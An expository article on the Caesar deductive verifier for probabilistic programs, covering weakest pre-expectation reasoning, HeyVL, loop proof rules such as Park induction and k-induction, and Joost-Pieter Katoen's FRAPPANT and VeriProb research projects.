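# The Caesar verifier and Joost-Pieter Katoen's FRAPPANT project on verifying probabilistic programs

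## Probabilistic programs and what the FRAPPANT project set out to do

A probabilistic program makes random choices while it runs, so two runs on the same input can end differently. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2023) gives examples that range from algorithms that toss coins and protocols for exchanging messages to models in physics and biology. The statistical models used in machine learning are a newer example. The paper introduced Caesar, software that checks mathematical claims about such programs. Caesar came out of FRAPPANT, a research project that the computer scientist Joost-Pieter Katoen led at RWTH Aachen University in Germany from 2018 to 2024.

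### A coin-tossing loop

The following loop is one of the smallest interesting probabilistic programs. It tosses a fair coin, counts the heads in a variable c, and stops at the first tail.

```
c := 0
cont := true
while cont:
    with probability 1/2:   c := c + 1
    otherwise:              cont := false
```

Someone might want to know the probability of an event in this program. The chance that c ends at exactly k is 1/2^(k+1), because the run needs k heads and then a tail. The chance that c ends at 3 or more is 1/8.

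Or perhaps an expected value, meaning the average of c over all runs, weighted by their probabilities. Call it E. Half the time the first toss is a tail and c stays at 0. Otherwise c has gone up by one and the game starts afresh, so E = ½·0 + ½·(1 + E), which gives E = 1. (The series 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + … has the same sum.)

The loop could in principle run for ever, because the coin could keep coming up heads. But the probability of n heads in a row is 1/2^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the loop ends with probability one. This is called almost-sure termination. *Weakest Precondition Reasoning for Expected Run-Times of Probabilistic Programs* (Kaminski, Katoen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a loop of this kind has no longest run, yet needs only two iterations on average. A program whose expected running time is finite has positive almost-sure termination.

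### The fair random walk

A program can end with probability one and still have an infinite expected running time. The standard example is the fair random walk, which *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) traces to a 1921 paper by the mathematician George Pólya.

A particle starts at position 1. At each step it moves up or down by one, with probability ½ each, and the program stops when the particle reaches 0. Let p be the probability that it ever reaches 0. The first step takes it there with probability ½. Otherwise it moves to 2 and must get from 2 to 1 and then from 1 to 0. Each of these has probability p, so together they have probability p². Therefore p = ½ + ½p², or (p − 1)² = 0, so p = 1 and the program stops with probability 1.

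Let T be the expected number of steps. The first step counts as 1, and in half of all cases two descents then remain, each of expected length T. Hence T = 1 + ½·2T = 1 + T. No finite number solves that equation, so the expected running time is infinite. Half of all walks end after a single step, but very long ones are common enough to make the average infinite.

This depends on the coin being exactly fair. If the particle moves down with probability 2/3, the equation becomes T = 1 + ⅓·2T, and T is 3. *Disproving (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting via Random Walks* (2026) gives the general theorem. A walk with a negative average step ends almost surely and in finite expected time. A walk with an average step of zero also ends almost surely, unless it stands still, but its expected running time is infinite. The size of the steps matters too. In *Positive Almost-Sure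 Termination of Polynomial Random Walks*, Winkler and Kovács (2025) proved that a walk whose steps grow as a polynomial in the number of iterations has a finite expected running time if the polynomial's degree exceeds both the degree of the drift and a threshold that depends on the coin.

Unlike ordinary programs, two probabilistic programs that each have a finite expected running time can also have an infinite one when run in sequence. In an example by Kaminski and colleagues, the first program tosses a coin until the first head and doubles a number x, initially 1, at every toss. The second counts x down to 0. The first takes two tosses on average, and the second takes x steps. When the second runs after the first, its expected number of steps is infinite, because the first leaves x = 2^n with probability 1/2^n. Each possible n therefore adds 2^n/2^n = 1 to the average, and there are infinitely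 many of them.

### Testing, model checking and proof

The obvious way to check a claim about a random program is to run it many times and average the results. This works well for the coin loop but is misleading for the random walk, because any batch of completed runs has a finite average length while the true average is infinite. It can also miss rare failures, since a bug that occurs once in a billion runs will most likely not appear in a million.

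At the other extreme, model checking is automatic. A tool such as Storm or PRISM explores every state the program can reach and computes the probabilities from those states. In its basic form, this requires a finite number of states, but even the coin loop has infinitely many, because c can be any whole number. For such programs, Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026) note in *Caesar* that Storm needs extra techniques such as partial exploration, which yield bounds on the expected value.

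Deductive verification, the main method in Caesar, involves neither running the program nor listing its states. It has three steps:

1. A person writes down the program together with a claim about it, for instance that the average of c is at most 1.
2. Software translates both into a logical formula whose validity implies the claim.
3. An SMT solver, a program that decides (where it can) whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution, tries to settle the matter.

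The advantage of a deductive proof is its generality. Suppose every cereal box contains one of N different coupons, all equally likely. A collector needs at most N·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) boxes on average to get the full set, which is about 29 for ten coupons. A model checker would normally confirm this bound for one value of N at a time, while a deductive proof, which Schröer and colleagues encoded for Caesar, covers every N at once. However, somebody usually has to supply part of the proof, above all for the loops.

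### The weakest pre-expectation

Reasoning about averages requires more than the truth values of ordinary logic, so expectations take the place of formulas. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019) defines an expectation as a function that gives every program state a non-negative number or infinity, where a state is a value for each variable. The word is a bit unfortunate, since an expectation is not an expected value. The variable c is an expectation, because each state gives it a number. So is [c ≥ 3], which is 1 in states where c is at least 3 and 0 in all others.

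The quantity measured at the end of the program is the post. For a program C and a post f, the weakest pre-expectation, or wp[C](f), is the function that gives each starting state s the expected value of f at the end:

wp[C](f)(s) = sum over all final states t of (probability that C, started in s, ends in t) · f(t)

Runs that never end add nothing to this sum. The result is therefore the probability that the program ends with c ≥ 3 when the post is [c ≥ 3], and the probability that it ends at all when the post is the constant 1.

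Nobody has to work out the sum run by run. There is a calculus for it, which Hark and colleagues take from Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan's 2005 book, and it goes through the program from the last line to the first. For an assignment x := e, replace x by e in the post. For two programs in sequence, push the post through the second and then push the result through the first. For a random choice, take the weighted average of the branches:

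wp[{C₁} [p] {C₂}](f) = p·wp[C₁](f) + (1 − p)·wp[C₂](f)

For one toss in the loop above, with c as the post, the heads branch turns c into c + 1 and the tails branch changes only cont. The result is ½(c + 1) + ½c = c + ½, so one toss adds half a head on average. In an example by Hark and colleagues, the program adds 5 to b with probability 4/5 and otherwise sets b to 10. The same calculation, with b as the post, gives 4/5·(b + 5) + 1/5·10 = 4b/5 + 6, so a run that starts with b = 10 ends with b at 14 on average.

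If a loop that never ends replaces the tails branch of the coin toss, the answer drops from c + ½ to ½(c + 1), because half of the runs count as zero. The weakest liberal pre-expectation (wlp), a variant for posts of at most 1, adds the probability that the program never ends. Schröer and colleagues mention a protocol by Michael Rabin in which computer processes toss coins to decide which one may use a shared resource. With wlp one can prove that, if two or more processes compete, the probability of selecting exactly one plus the probability of running forever is at least 2/3.

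The wp is harder to calculate for loops. *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (2020) defines the wp of a loop as a least fixed point, in effect the limit reached by allowing more and more iterations. For the coin loop, counting only runs of at most one, two, three and four tosses gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 11/16, which approach 1. The limit is easy to guess here, but in general it is not computable, so people prove a bound on it instead. The bound claimed for the starting state is the pre.

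### The FRAPPANT grant

Katoen came to this kind of reasoning from model checking. In an interview by Kaminski (2023), *On Research with Joost-Pieter Katoen*, he recalled reading McIver and Morgan's book and liking the move from finite models to symbolic descriptions of infinite ones. He visited them in 2009, and from then on the aim was to see how much of the method a computer could carry out.

FRAPPANT pursued that idea with an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), number 787914, worth €2,491,250. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, all of it went to RWTH Aachen. The project page, RWTH Aachen University's *FRAPPANT*, gives the project's dates as 1 November 2018 to 31 October 2024. Besides Katoen, it lists Kevin Batz, Lutz Klinkenberg, Bahare Salmani and Philipp Schröer as researchers, and Joshua Moerman, Mingshuai Chen, Benjamin Kaminski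 and Marcin Szymczak as former members.

The proposal, which CORDIS publishes in summary, has a long list of aims:

- invariant synthesis, which means finding automatically the guessed expectations that bound a loop
- checking whether two programs are equivalent
- parameter synthesis, or finding values for a program's open parameters that make it meet a requirement
- repairing faulty programs, and checking how robust they are
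- exact inference, which means computing, rather than estimating, the distribution that results once a program takes observed data into account

The applicants planned to try all this out on probabilistic graphical models, randomised algorithms and autonomous robots.

When the award became known in April 2018, Katoen publicly argued for the project on safety grounds. He said self-driving cars would rely on probabilistic software, which would therefore affect people's daily safety. Simulation was not good enough, he argued, because nobody knows when to stop simulating and because it guarantees nothing under extreme conditions. University of Twente's *Making 'uncertain software' predictable* (2018) reports these arguments, and the Dutch trade magazine Computable quotes him making similar ones. Katoen wanted to calculate a program's effects before anyone runs it. His later lecture slides, *Probabilistic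 Programs. Verified. Push Button*, describe the objective more technically as a simple proof calculus that works on the source code itself, with as much automation as possible.

The project's final report on CORDIS, *Formal Reasoning About Probabilistic Programs*, lists nine outputs. Judging mostly by the CORDIS publication list, people outside the project's staff often contributed to them.

- **Infinite-state programs:** first algorithms for verifying them automatically, in papers of 2020 and 2021. The closest matches in the publication list are PrIC3 and latticed k-induction, by Batz, Kaminski, Katoen, Matheja, Schröer and others.
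- **Sensitivity:** a calculus that bounds the distance between executions of a program (Aguirre, Barthe, Hsu, Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja, 2021).
- **Pointers:** a separation logic for random programs that manipulate dynamic data structures (Batz, Kaminski, Katoen, Matheja and Noll, 2019).
- **Generating functions:** a way to represent a program's whole output distribution as a power series (Klinkenberg, Batz, Kaminski, Katoen, Moerman and Winkler, 2020).
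- **Equivalence:** a class of loops for which software can decide whether a given loop-free program does the same job (Chen, Katoen, Klinkenberg and Winkler, 2022).
- **Amortised running time:** a calculus for average costs spread over many operations on a data structure (Batz, Kaminski, Katoen, Matheja and Verscht, 2023).
- **Bayesian networks:** a method for finding the smallest change to a network's probabilities that meets a given threshold (Salmani and Katoen, 2023).
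- **Termination:** an automated tool that checks both almost-sure termination and finite expected running time, from joint work with TU Vienna (Moosbrugger, Bartocci, Katoen and Kovács).
- **Caesar:** the deductive verifier (Schröer, Batz, Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja, 2023).

The project delivered much of the theory in its proposal. Its publications cover equivalence and robustness, the latter through the sensitivity calculus, as well as invariant synthesis and exact inference. None of the nine outputs concerns the cars or robots mentioned in the proposal.

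The result the team calls ground-breaking is a formal language for writing expectations, developed by Batz, Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja. It is not one of the nine. If the post can be written in this language, so can the weakest pre-expectation of any program in their programming language. Batz told Junges (2025), in *On the ETAPS 2025 Dissertation Award*, that the language includes all the loop invariants needed for programs with numeric variables, and that it paved the way for Caesar. Even when an invariant can be written in the language, there may be no known way to find it. The team also describes its termination tool and Caesar as the first and most powerful of their kind. This is the team's own assessment, and Caesar has hardly any direct rivals, so calling it the most powerful is a modest claim.

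### VeriProb, the follow-on grant

In January 2024 the ERC gave Katoen a second, much smaller grant to turn Caesar into something industry might use. VeriProb (number 101158076) was a Proof of Concept grant, a type worth €150,000 according to ERA Portal Austria's *ERC announces 102 new Proof of Concept grants* (2024). It ran from 1 November 2024 to 30 April 2026, according to RWTH Aachen University's *VERIPROB*.

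According to the proposal on CORDIS, the project would explore commercial uses for the verifier through a market analysis and talks with potential users. The technical plans included invariant synthesis, program slicing (cutting a program down to the parts that matter for a proof or an error) and support for Stan, a popular language for statistical models.

The results, also on CORDIS, are uneven. Slicing is done, and a component named Brutus now locates the parts of a program behind a failed proof. Invariant synthesis got as far as prototypes and thesis work. The team has a prototype translator for Stan and the first part of a proof that it translates correctly, but has left full integration into Caesar for later. The team also added features that the proposal's summary had not mentioned, including a link to the model checker Storm. About 60 master's students in Aachen worked with Caesar,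 as did about 60 people, mostly doctoral students, at a summer school in California. In a 46-page market analysis, the association aixsolution recommended starting with distributed systems and digital infrastructure.

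## Writing a program and a claimed bound for Caesar

To check a program with Caesar, a user writes it in HeyVL, a small programming language with extra statements for claims and assumptions. HeyVL is an intermediate language, so other tools can translate programs into it, just as several verifiers for ordinary programs share Boogie, Why3 and Viper. *A deductive verifier for probabilistic programs* (Schröer, 2024), a master's thesis from 2022, described an early version.

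A HeyVL program is a collection of procedures. One toss of the coin from the loop above looks roughly like this:

```
proc toss(x: UInt) -> (y: UInt)
    pre  x + 1/2
    post y
{
    var heads: Bool = flip(0.5)
    if heads { y = x + 1 } else { y = x }
}
```

The procedure takes a number x and returns a number y. The post is y, and the pre, x + ½, is the claimed bound on the expected value of y. The keyword `proc` makes this a lower bound. Working backwards from the post gives x + ½, as in section 1, so Caesar has to check that x + ½ ≤ x + ½.

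Changing the keyword to `coproc` makes the claimed bound an upper bound, so Caesar checks ≥ instead. Both checks succeed, which proves that the expected value is exactly x + ½. If the pre were x, the `proc` would still pass but the `coproc` would fail.

### Why upper bounds need their own statements

Ordinary verifiers prove only lower bounds. They show that whenever the precondition is true, the postcondition will be true at the end. If false counts as 0 and true as 1, this means that the precondition is at most the value calculated from the program. Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2023) note in *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs* that upper bounds have received little attention. Probabilistic programs require both, because an engineer wants a success probability to be at least a given value, and a failure probability or running time to be at most a given value.

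In a proc, a large calculated value makes the claim easier to satisfy, so infinity acts as "true" and 0 as "false". These roles are reversed in a coproc. A statement that tells the verifier to ignore some case should produce infinity in a proc, because every lower bound then holds. In a coproc, the same infinity would make every finite upper bound fail, so HeyVL has a second version of each such statement, with "co" in front of its name.

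Random assignments and rewards work the same way in both directions. A random assignment takes the weighted average of the post, like the random choices in section 1. The statement `reward a` adds `a` to the post. A user who puts `reward 1` before every coin toss and takes 0 as the post gets the expected number of tosses.

The remaining statements do not correspond to anything a computer would execute. For a post f, their rules are:

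| Statement | Value before it | Dual | Value before the dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| assert g | the smaller of g and f | coassert g | the larger of g and f |
| assume g | ∞ where g ≤ f, otherwise f | coassume g | 0 where g ≥ f, otherwise f |
| havoc x | infimum of f over all values of x | cohavoc x | supremum of f over all values of x |
| validate | ∞ where f = ∞, otherwise 0 | covalidate | 0 where f = 0, otherwise ∞ |

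An assert caps the value. A havoc discards the old value of x and takes the worst case for a lower bound. If x can be any whole number from 0 up and the postexpectation is x + 2, havoc gives 2 and cohavoc gives infinity.

The rule for `assume` is unusual. With `assume 5` and the post x, a state with x = 7 gets infinity because 7 is at least 5, while a state with x = 3 keeps its 3. Schröer and colleagues adapted this numerical version of "if … then" from Gödel logics, a family of logics with more than two truth values. It behaves like ordinary implication when the assumption is a true-or-false condition. HeyVL writes such a condition b as ?(b), which is infinity where b holds and 0 elsewhere, so `assume ?(b)` leaves the post unchanged where b holds and gives infinity elsewhere.

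An if-statement can be built from `assume` and HeyVL's choice between two branches, which takes the smaller of their values. One branch starts with `assume ?(b)` and the other with `assume ?(not b)`. In any state, the branch whose condition is false has an infinite value, so the minimum is the value of the branch that the program would take.

The implication also turns a claim into a single formula. An inequality g ≤ f holds in every state exactly when the implication from g to f is infinite in every state. The formulas belong to HeyLo, a logic whose truth values are the non-negative numbers and infinity. HeyLo has sums, products, minima, maxima, infima and suprema, and its designers modelled it on the expectation language described in section 1.

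A weakness of the 2023 design was that assume and coassume each had a rule but no independent meaning. The team admitted that its notion of a correct procedure was ad hoc, and suggested that a game between players might provide the missing meaning. In 2026 Schröer and colleagues reported such a meaning, based on stochastic games with a referee, and a proof that it agrees with the backward rules.

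### A die made from three coins

A program can simulate a fair die with three fair coins. Each coin gives a bit, and the three bits give a number r from 1 to 8. The program discards runs in which r is 7 or 8.

```
a := 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each
b := 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each
c := 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each
r := 4*a + 2*b + c + 1
assert ?(r <= 6)
```

The expected value of r among the remaining runs should be 3.5, as for any fair die. HeyVL's backward rules do not directly produce a conditional expected value like this one. It equals the expected value of r with discarded runs counted as 0, divided by the probability that a run is not discarded.

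For the numerator, the post is r. The assert turns this into r where r ≤ 6 and 0 otherwise. Going back past the toss for c, Caesar averages pairs of outcomes:

- a = 0, b = 0: ½·1 + ½·2 = 1.5
- a = 0, b = 1: ½·3 + ½·4 = 3.5
- a = 1, b = 0: ½·5 + ½·6 = 5.5
- a = 1, b = 1: ½·0 + ½·0 = 0

Going back past b gives 2.5 for a = 0 and 2.75 for a = 1. Going back past a gives 2.625.

The post is 1 for the denominator. Six of the eight outcomes remain, so the same procedure gives 6/8 = 0.75. Dividing 2.625 by 0.75 gives 3.5.

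Proving that the conditional value is *at most* 3.5 requires an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator. The HeyVL version therefore uses a coproc with pre 2.625 and post r for the upper bound, and a proc with pre 0.75 and post 1 for the lower bound. Both have the same body. Schröer and colleagues checked the pair in 0.02 seconds.

The denominator above uses wlp, which includes runs that never end. Some researchers use wp instead and divide by the probability that a run both ends and survives. The two definitions agree for the die, since every run ends after three tosses, but they can give different answers for a program that may loop forever. HeyVL can express either.

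### The trap in procedure calls

When one procedure calls another, Caesar relies on the called procedure's claimed bound instead of copying its body into the place of the call. With copying, Caesar would have to check the same body for every call, and the copying would never end for a procedure that calls itself.

Ordinary verifiers handle a procedure call by asserting the procedure's precondition, havocking its outputs, and then assuming its postcondition. The 2023 paper uses two small procedures, foo and bar, to show that this method fails for expected values.

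The procedure foo tosses a fair coin and aborts on one of the two outcomes. Its pre x and post 2x are correct, since ½·2x + ½·0 = x. The procedure bar only calls foo. Its pre and post are both x, so the claimed bound is that the expected value of x after the call is at least x. This is false for every positive x, because half of the runs abort and the true value is x/2.

When x = 4, the recipe replaces the call with `assert 4` followed by `assume 8`. The post of bar is 4. Since 8 is larger than 4, the `assume` leaves it at 4, and the `assert` takes the smaller of 4 and 4. The result, 4, equals the bound claimed for bar, so the verifier accepts the bound even though it is twice the true value.

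The problem is the assume. It checks that foo's post is no larger than the post that bar needs, and the check fails because 8 is greater than 4. In ordinary logic a failed check gives false, but with numbers it gives 4, which looks like a valid value.

The recipe can be repaired by putting `validate`, which turns any value below infinity into 0, between the assert and the assume. The failed check then gives 0, the assert takes the smaller of 4 and 0, and Caesar rejects `bar` because 4 is not at most 0. Schröer and colleagues proved that the repaired recipe never gives more than the called procedure's true value.

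The call rule can give less, though. Suppose bar claimed only x/2, which is true. The check still compares 2x with x, fails, and gives 0, so Caesar rejects a correct claim. The user has to restate foo with pre x/2 and post x, because the call rule does not derive this from the original specification, even though it follows directly by dividing by two.

The recipe also covers procedures that call themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a procedure walks through a list and tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to continue or hang forever. The claim is that it finishes with probability at most (½)^n on a list of length n. One branch hangs and contributes 0, while the other calls the procedure on a list of length n − 1, for which Caesar uses the claim itself. The average is ½·(½)^(n−1) = (½)^n, as required. Using the claim in its own proof is sound for an upper bound on wp because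 any run that ends makes only finitely many calls, and runs that never end add nothing.

### From HeyLo to Z3

Z3, the SMT solver that Caesar uses, supports real numbers but not infinity as a value. Caesar therefore represents each value as a pair of a non-negative real number and a flag that is true if the value is infinite. To add two pairs, it adds the numbers and sets the flag if either flag was set. Multiplication needs a special case, because 0 times infinity has to be 0. The team also tried one of Z3's own data types for this and found it slower overall.

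Infima and suprema are harder, since an infimum over all values of x involves infinitely many cases. Caesar can often eliminate these operators by moving them to the outside of the formula and replacing them with fresh variables. For example, to show that a supremum is at most 5, it is enough to show that every value is at most 5. Schröer and colleagues say that eliminating these operators is not always possible but matters a great deal for performance.

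The formula's size is another problem, because each branch can double it. Twenty branches in a row could produce a million copies of the post. Caesar stores shared parts once and unfolds them only when necessary. As it does so, it runs small Z3 queries to check which branches are possible, and drops the rest.

The remaining check for the single coin toss is whether any whole number x makes x + ½ greater than ½·x + ½·(x + 1). None does, so the claim holds.

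### Functions that Z3 does not know

Many bounds involve functions that are not built in. The coupon collector's bound from section 1 uses the harmonic numbers, H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. A user can declare such a function and describe it by axioms:

- H(0) = 0
- H(n + 1) = H(n) + 1/(n + 1) for every n

Z3 can then apply the second axiom as often as it needs. Schröer and colleagues found that a few applications often suffice, because a typical check compares one step of a program with the next and does not need the numerical value of H(1000). Z3 may keep unfolding the definition forever, so later versions of Caesar can give it a limited amount of "fuel", which runs out after a set number of steps.

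Caesar does not check the axioms, so a proof is only as reliable as they are. If someone mistakenly wrote both H(0) = 0 and H(0) = 1, every claim would follow. The two axioms above are easy to check by eye, but a long list of facts about exponentials or logarithms is harder, and anyone relying on a Caesar proof should read that list as carefully as the claimed bound.

### Continuous distributions

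In 2023 Caesar could sample only from distributions with finitely many outcomes, so it could not sample a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, for which the weighted average becomes an integral. In *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs*, Batz, Katoen and colleagues (2025) worked around this limit without changing the logic.

Their example is a program that estimates π. It picks a random point (x, y) in the unit square and adds 1 to a counter if the point lies within distance 1 of the corner (0, 0). The expected increase is the area of a quarter circle, π/4, or about 0.785. An exact answer is awkward for a solver, because π is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

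So Batz and colleagues approximate the integral by a Riemann sum. Cutting each side of the square into 16 parts gives 256 small squares. The quarter circle touches 214 of them, which gives an upper bound of 214/256, or about 0.836. Only 183 lie entirely inside it, which gives a lower bound of 183/256, or about 0.715. They use a slightly looser upper bound of 0.85.

The method takes the largest or smallest value in each piece, which HeyVL can already express with cohavoc and havoc, respectively. Picking the piece is an ordinary random choice with finitely many outcomes. Evaluating the post at only one point per piece could give a result that is too high or too low, with no way to tell which. Replacing x and y by their average of ½ would be even worse, because the point (½, ½) lies inside the quarter circle and the answer would be 1.

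The bounds are always correct but not always close to the true value, and using more pieces can make them worse. For the probability that x is at least ½, two pieces give a lower bound of ½, which is exact, but three give only ⅓. For programs without loops, the bounds approach the true value as the number of pieces grows, under mild conditions.

For programs with loops, using more pieces may never bring the upper bound close to the true value. Batz and colleagues describe a program that picks a random number z between 0 and 1 and then searches for a fraction equal to z. Almost every real number is irrational, so the search succeeds with probability 0. But every piece of the interval, however small, contains a fraction, so the upper sum is 1 no matter how many pieces there are.

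The method directly supports only uniform distributions. A program can produce some others by applying a formula to a uniformly distributed random number, but the normal distribution, which statisticians use most, needs a formula outside the fragment for which the paper guarantees a decision. The authors also say the approach suits random processes with loops better than statistics on large data sets, because thousands of observations would make the formula to be checked too big. Schröer and colleagues expect the same difficulty in larger software projects, particularly in machine learning. They also plan a library of continuous distributions.

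### Was Caesar the first?

The 2023 paper describes Caesar as, to its authors' knowledge, the first infrastructure for deductive verification based on expectations. The claim to be first depends largely on the word "infrastructure".

Computers had checked proofs about expectations long before Caesar. In 2005, Joe Hurd, McIver and Morgan put the wp calculus into a proof assistant, with a component that generated the conditions to prove. *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2018) reported that several independent implementations of expectation-based methods existed and had been used to verify interesting programs.

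Their own system, Ellora, runs inside EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography that, according to *Formalization of security* (2026), combines several program logics with calls to SMT solvers. In Ellora, a claim is a true-or-false statement about the whole distribution of outcomes. This makes it easy to state some properties that are awkward to express with expectations, such as the independence of two variables. But a person writes most of the proof. The coupon collector took 27 lines of program and 184 of proof, and a network routing algorithm took 100 lines of program and 1,140 of proof. Ellora also relies on axioms for some results, including some standard bounds on how far a random sum strays from its mean.

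EasyCrypt has since gained eHL, a logic by Martin Avanzini, Barthe and others that uses expectations. It is the most similar to Caesar, but it appeared in 2024, a year after Caesar, and handles only upper bounds. Neither eHL nor Ellora supports recursion or the conditioning that the die example needs to discard runs. Dafny-VMC, an extension of the verifier Dafny, has a narrower purpose. It proves that code samples from the right distribution, treating the code as a function that consumes a stream of random bits.

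So Caesar was not the first software to check a proof about expected values. The claim holds in a narrower form, because none of these earlier systems offered a common language in which users could write many different proof rules, for both upper and lower bounds, and pass the resulting conditions to a solver. It is harder to tell whether Caesar is also better in practice, because there is no standard set of test problems for such tools. The team names building one as future work.

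## Proving a bound for a loop and judging the verdict

Caesar can work backwards through a loop-free program automatically. For a loop, it needs a proof rule, a theorem that replaces reasoning about all iterations with a finite list of checks. Most proof rules also need a guess from the user.

### Park induction

The standard rule for upper bounds is Park induction, named after the computer scientist David Park. The user guesses an expectation I for the loop. For a post f, let Φ(I) be the value that one iteration gives:

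- where the loop condition holds, Φ(I) = wp[loop body](I)
- where it does not hold, Φ(I) = f

If Φ(I) ≤ I in every state, then I is called an inductive invariant, and wp[loop](f) ≤ I. This holds because the wp of the loop is the limit of the values we get by starting from 0 and applying Φ repeatedly, which counts more and more of the runs. The first value, 0, is at most I. Whenever a value is at most I, the next one is at most Φ(I), which is itself at most I. The limit is therefore also at most I.

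In the coin loop from section 1, the average number of further heads is 1, so c + 1 is the natural guess. Suppose cont is true. After heads, the guess is worth c + 2, and after tails it is worth c + 1. The average is c + 1.5, which is more than c + 1, so the check fails even though the bound is true. It fails because the guess adds one more head even for runs that have already stopped.

A better guess is c + 1 while cont holds and c otherwise. Now tails is worth only c, and the average is ½(c + 2) + ½c = c + 1. Once the loop has stopped, the guess and the post are both c. The check passes. In HeyVL it looks roughly like this, where `ite` means "if, then, else":

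```
@wp
coproc coins(start: UInt) -> (c: UInt)
    pre  start + 1
    post c
{
    c = start
    var cont: Bool = true
    @invariant(ite(cont, c + 1, c))
    while cont {
        var heads: Bool = flip(0.5)
        if heads { c = c + 1 } else { cont = false }
    }
}
```

*Dijkstra Goes Random* (Katoen, 2024) gives the version for a biased coin. If heads has probability p, the invariant is c + p/(1 − p) while the loop runs, so a coin with p = 0.9 gives nine heads on average.

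Caesar expands the `@invariant` line into HeyVL's verification statements, much as it does for a procedure call. The result is the guessed invariant I if the check passes and infinity if it fails, so a wrong guess can never prove a finite upper bound.

### k-induction

The plain guess c + 1 is still usable, with a stronger rule called k-induction. For k = 2 it works as follows:

1. Calculate Φ(I), as before.
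2. Cap it at the guess by taking J, the smaller of Φ(I) and I.
3. Check that Φ(J) ≤ I.

With I = c + 1, the one-step value is c + 1.5 while cont holds and c afterwards. Capping these values at I gives c + 1 and c, which is the better guess from above, without the user having to think of the case distinction. One more step gives c + 1 again, so the check passes.

The rule is sound because J is itself an inductive invariant. Step 3 gives Φ(J) ≤ I, and Φ(J) ≤ Φ(I) because J ≤ I. Hence Φ(J) is at most the minimum of I and Φ(I), which is J.

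A larger k means more rounds of capping and stepping, and each round makes the formula larger. In the 2023 benchmarks by Schröer and colleagues, a protocol for resending lost packets took 72 lines of HeyVL and 0.03 seconds with k = 5, and 138 lines and 0.46 seconds with k = 11. With k = 23 it took 270 lines, and Caesar timed out after ten seconds.

### Lower bounds

It is tempting to turn the inequality around and say that I ≤ Φ(I) makes I a lower bound. In ordinary verification the corresponding rule works, at least for programs that terminate. Hark and colleagues used this loop to show that it fails for expected values:

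```
while x ≠ 0:
    with probability 1/2:   x := 0
    otherwise:              y := y + 1
```

If x is not 0 at the start, the final value of y is y + 1 on average, for the same reason as in the coin loop. Now take the guess y + 1 + 2^y while x ≠ 0, and y otherwise. One iteration gives

½·y + ½·((y + 1) + 1 + 2^(y+1)) = y + 1 + 2^y

so the guess passes the check with equality. But it is far too high. For y = 10 it gives 1,035, and the true value is 11.

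After n iterations, only a fraction 1/2^n of the runs are still going, but the guess adds an extra 2^(y+n) to the value of each. The product is 2^y for every n, yet this extra amount is never part of a finished run's final value. Φ has more than one fixed point. The wp is the smallest, but the reversed check also passes for larger ones.

Hark and colleagues repaired the rule with the optional stopping theorem, a result from probability theory about when a fair game stays fair for a player who can choose when to quit. As Schröer and colleagues encoded it, the repaired rule has these conditions besides I ≤ Φ(I):

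- The loop has a finite expected running time.
- The guess equals the post wherever the loop has stopped.
- Φ(I) is finite.
- There is one constant that bounds the average change in I over an iteration, whatever the state.

The bad guess fails only the last condition, because it changes by 1 + 2^y on either coin flip outcome and no constant bounds that amount. The correct value, which is y + 1 when x ≠ 0 and y otherwise, changes by exactly 1 each time, so it satisfies the rule.

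The running-time condition needs its own proof, but Park induction works here. Each iteration counts as 1, and the guessed bound on the expected number of remaining iterations is 2 while x ≠ 0 and 0 otherwise. When x ≠ 0, the calculation gives 1 + ½·0 + ½·2 = 2, which matches the guess, so the loop needs at most two iterations on average. Caesar checked the whole example, 93 lines of HeyVL, in 0.07 seconds.

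Another method, ω-invariants, needs no running-time condition. The user supplies a whole sequence of guesses I₀, I₁, I₂, …, with I₀ ≤ Φ(0) and each next guess at most Φ of the one before. Their supremum is then a lower bound. For the coin loop, the sequence

Iₙ = c + 1 − (c + n + 1)/2^n while cont holds, and c otherwise

works, and it approaches c + 1. Together with the upper bound from Park induction, this proves that the value is exactly c + 1. In principle such a sequence exists for every true lower bound, but the user has to find a formula for it and the solver has to deal with the limit.

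Bounds on probabilities are often easier to prove. The reversed check *is* sound for wlp, which adds the probability of running forever to wp. This is because all values stay at or below 1, which rules out unbounded terms like 2^y. If the loop also ends almost surely, wlp and wp agree, so the bound also holds for wp.

### Proving that a loop ends

For almost-sure termination, Caesar has a rule that Annabelle McIver and colleagues published in 2018. The user supplies a non-negative "distance" V, which must be positive as long as the loop runs and must not increase on average. In each iteration, V must also have some minimum probability of falling by some minimum amount. Both minimums may get smaller as V grows, but not larger.

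The fair random walk from section 1 satisfies this when its position is used as the distance. The average change is 0, and the position falls by 1 with probability ½.

In a harder example by McIver and colleagues, the particle moves down from position x with probability x/(2x + 1), which is slightly less than one half, so its position rises on average. The harmonic number H(x) works instead. A step down reduces it by 1/x and a step up raises it by 1/(x + 1). Multiplied by their probabilities, both changes come to 1/(2x + 1), so they cancel. Caesar took 1.94 seconds on the termination benchmark with harmonic numbers and about 0.05 seconds on each of the other three.

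A stricter rule, by Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, requires the distance to fall by at least a fixed amount on average. Any loop that satisfies this rule has a finite expected running time, so the fair walk cannot satisfy it.

### Which rule supports which claim

A rule may overestimate or underestimate the true value. If an overestimate lies below the claimed upper bound, the true value does too, so the claim holds. An underestimate above the bound shows that the claim is false. The table follows the classification that Schröer and colleagues published in 2026.

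| Goal | Value needed | Rules for wp | Rules for wlp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove an upper bound or refute a lower bound | exact or too high | Park induction, k-induction | finite unrolling, ω-invariants |
| Prove a lower bound or refute an upper bound | exact or too low | finite unrolling, ω-invariants, the rule by Hark and colleagues | Park induction, k-induction |

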